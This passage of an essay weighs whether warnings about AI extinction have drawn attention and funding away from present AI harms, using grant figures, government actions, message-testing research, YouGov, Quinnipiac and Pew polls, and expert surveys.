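Critics of AI companies also gained Twitter followers at least as fast during the wave of warnings as before it. Bender, Meredith Whittaker and Arvind Narayanan each had a sudden jump in followers. However, all three were publicly disputing the warnings, so some of these new followers may have followed them because of the dispute over extinction rather than their work on present harms.

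Grants bear more directly on the institutional claim. The Ford and MacArthur foundations are major funders of AI ethics, and three of their recipients had grants both before and after the warnings.

| Funder and recipient | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Ford, Algorithmic Justice League | $0.57 million over five years | $1.33 million over three years |
| Ford, Distributed AI Research Institute | $1.00 million over three years | $1.10 million over two years |
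| MacArthur, AI for the People | $0.20 million over two years | $0.35 million over two years |

Ford's annual support for the Algorithmic Justice League, which Joy Buolamwini founded, roughly quadrupled. This rules out the worst fear, that money for AI ethics would disappear immediately. But foundations can take many months to decide on a grant, so they may have started considering some of these grants before the warnings. Ford and MacArthur were also among the funders least likely to change their priorities. Distraction would be easier to detect at a government research agency or a new donor with no settled view.

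### Money and regulation since 2023

Later figures on conference papers and funding mostly show growth in both fields. The funding figures show no money moving from one field to the other, but they would not include grants that a foundation decided not to make.

Governments' agendas provide better evidence of distraction. Extreme dangers dominated the roundtables at Bletchley Park, and the EU dropped large-scale discrimination from the compulsory list of risks in its Code of Practice. Britain also told its AI institute not to work on bias, although ministers justified that change by citing national security rather than extinction.

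Some examples count against the distraction hypothesis. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI also covered bias, fraud, privacy and jobs. Buolamwini called the order quite comprehensive, though she warned in the month of its release that hypothetical harms were drawing away resources and lawmakers' attention. Members of Congress introduced bills that year on deepfakes, workers' rights and elections. However, introducing a bill takes little effort, and these examples don't show what Congress would have done if existential risk had received less attention.

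The Paris and New Delhi summits are a rough test of whether extreme risks and present harms compete for governments' attention. If extreme risks had been displacing present harms, then present harms should have gained attention when governments lost interest in extinction, but they gained very little. President Trump's repeal of Biden's order likewise removed protections against both. The two may compete for a place on the agenda in some years, but since 2025 governments have put investment and growth ahead of both.

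### Which warnings move people

Some campaigners who fear extinction have concluded that they should talk about other subjects. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling.

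Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall and last or second to last in most groups, though people aged 18 to 24 placed it fourth. The mental health score is less reliable because one odd message about an AI therapist lowered it.

Unlike the Zurich experiments, this method forces people to choose between messages, and those about present harms won easily. But it measures only relative appeal, and a message can come last and still persuade people. Three sentences are also a small sample of what could be said about extinction. The researchers work for advocacy and campaigning organisations that want the public to demand regulation of AI, including its catastrophic risks. They had no obvious reason to want the extinction messages to fail, although the result supports the strategy they recommend.

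They explain the result by people's reluctance to think about death, their poor grasp of exponential growth and their lack of any experience comparable to an AI takeover, but acknowledge that they have not tested these explanations on AI. Their search data are more useful here. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low even after the 2023 statement and the Bletchley summit, while searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported suicides linked to chatbots. The researchers note that searches are volatile, but if so few people were looking up extinction, the topic cannot have drawn much attention away from other concerns about AI.

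Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger about present harms will lead to independent audits, testing before release and legal liability, which could also reduce catastrophic risks. Their hope reverses the distraction hypothesis, since attention to present harms would help the campaign against extinction. They admit that politicians might stop at age limits for chatbots.

### What the public worries about

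If fear of extinction displaced other fears about AI, we might expect those fears to fall as it rose. YouGov found that the share of Americans concerned about AI ending the human race rose from 37% to 43% between March and June 2025. Over the same months, the share who were very concerned about deepfakes rose from 58% to 63%, and the share very concerned about dependence on technology rose from 45% to 50%. Workers' concern about losing their own jobs or hours stayed at about 35%, where it had been since 2023. People seem to become more worried or less worried about AI in general, which would hide a small distraction effect.

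The 2025 figures were not a record, as a YouGov poll from the time of the 2023 pause letter had found 46% concerned about AI ending the human race, though AI ranked only fifth among nine possible causes of extinction. The pollsters had changed the wording to avoid suggesting that AI could end humanity, but got almost the same answer as before. Views among the parties' supporters may have diverged since then. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals between 2023 and 2026 but hardly changed among conservatives (45% to 44%).

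Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in September 2026, after a series of warnings about rogue AI agents, that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. This was much higher than YouGov's figure, but the question was easier to agree with because it asked whether AI "could potentially threaten" survival, so the two figures do not measure a rise. Asked to choose, 52% worried more about people using AI to harm humanity and 33% more about AI agents acting on their own. The share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives was 53%, little changed since March, so the warnings evidently had not reassured people about everyday harm.

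The longest series comes from Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). The share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023 and was 52% again in 2026. ChatGPT and the extinction warnings both arrived during that rise, so their effects cannot be separated using this series.

### How experts compare

In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024), Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues asked 120 AI experts and 400 registered American voters about 18 risks, from biased systems to the collapse of civilisation. Voters thought the risks were more likely and more damaging than the experts did, and more of them wanted to slow AI down. Both groups considered existential risks much less likely than economic or ethical ones but considerably more damaging, a distinction that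 Hoes and Gilardi's participants did not make.

The researchers suggest that this shared view makes the debate over near-term and long-term risks effectively moot. That goes too far, because people can agree on every probability and still disagree about what to do first. The experts were also a small and possibly unusual group, since the researchers emailed 8,000 people and offered each a $50 gift card.

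Estimates of the risk depend heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers gave a median probability of 5% that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. The mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very high numbers. In the paper's own survey, the audience at a Harvard event gave a mean of 50.5% before the event began, presumably because worried people are more likely to attend.

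*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, about a tenth of those invited. Of these, 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% thought people generally overstated those risks, so at least a fifth agreed with both statements. The more moderate critics have long argued roughly this, that someone can take extinction seriously and still think it gets too much attention.

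Experts who have to choose also pick a mix of present and future harms, so a regulator who followed them would have to work on both at once. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each picked the three risks, out of 24, that worried them most for the years 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of the experts, followed by the centralisation of power at 23.5% and disinformation at 22.1%. Dangerous capabilities and the loss of a shared sense of reality tied at 21.6%. Random choices would have given each risk 12.5%, so experts chose even the top risk only about twice as often as chance would predict.
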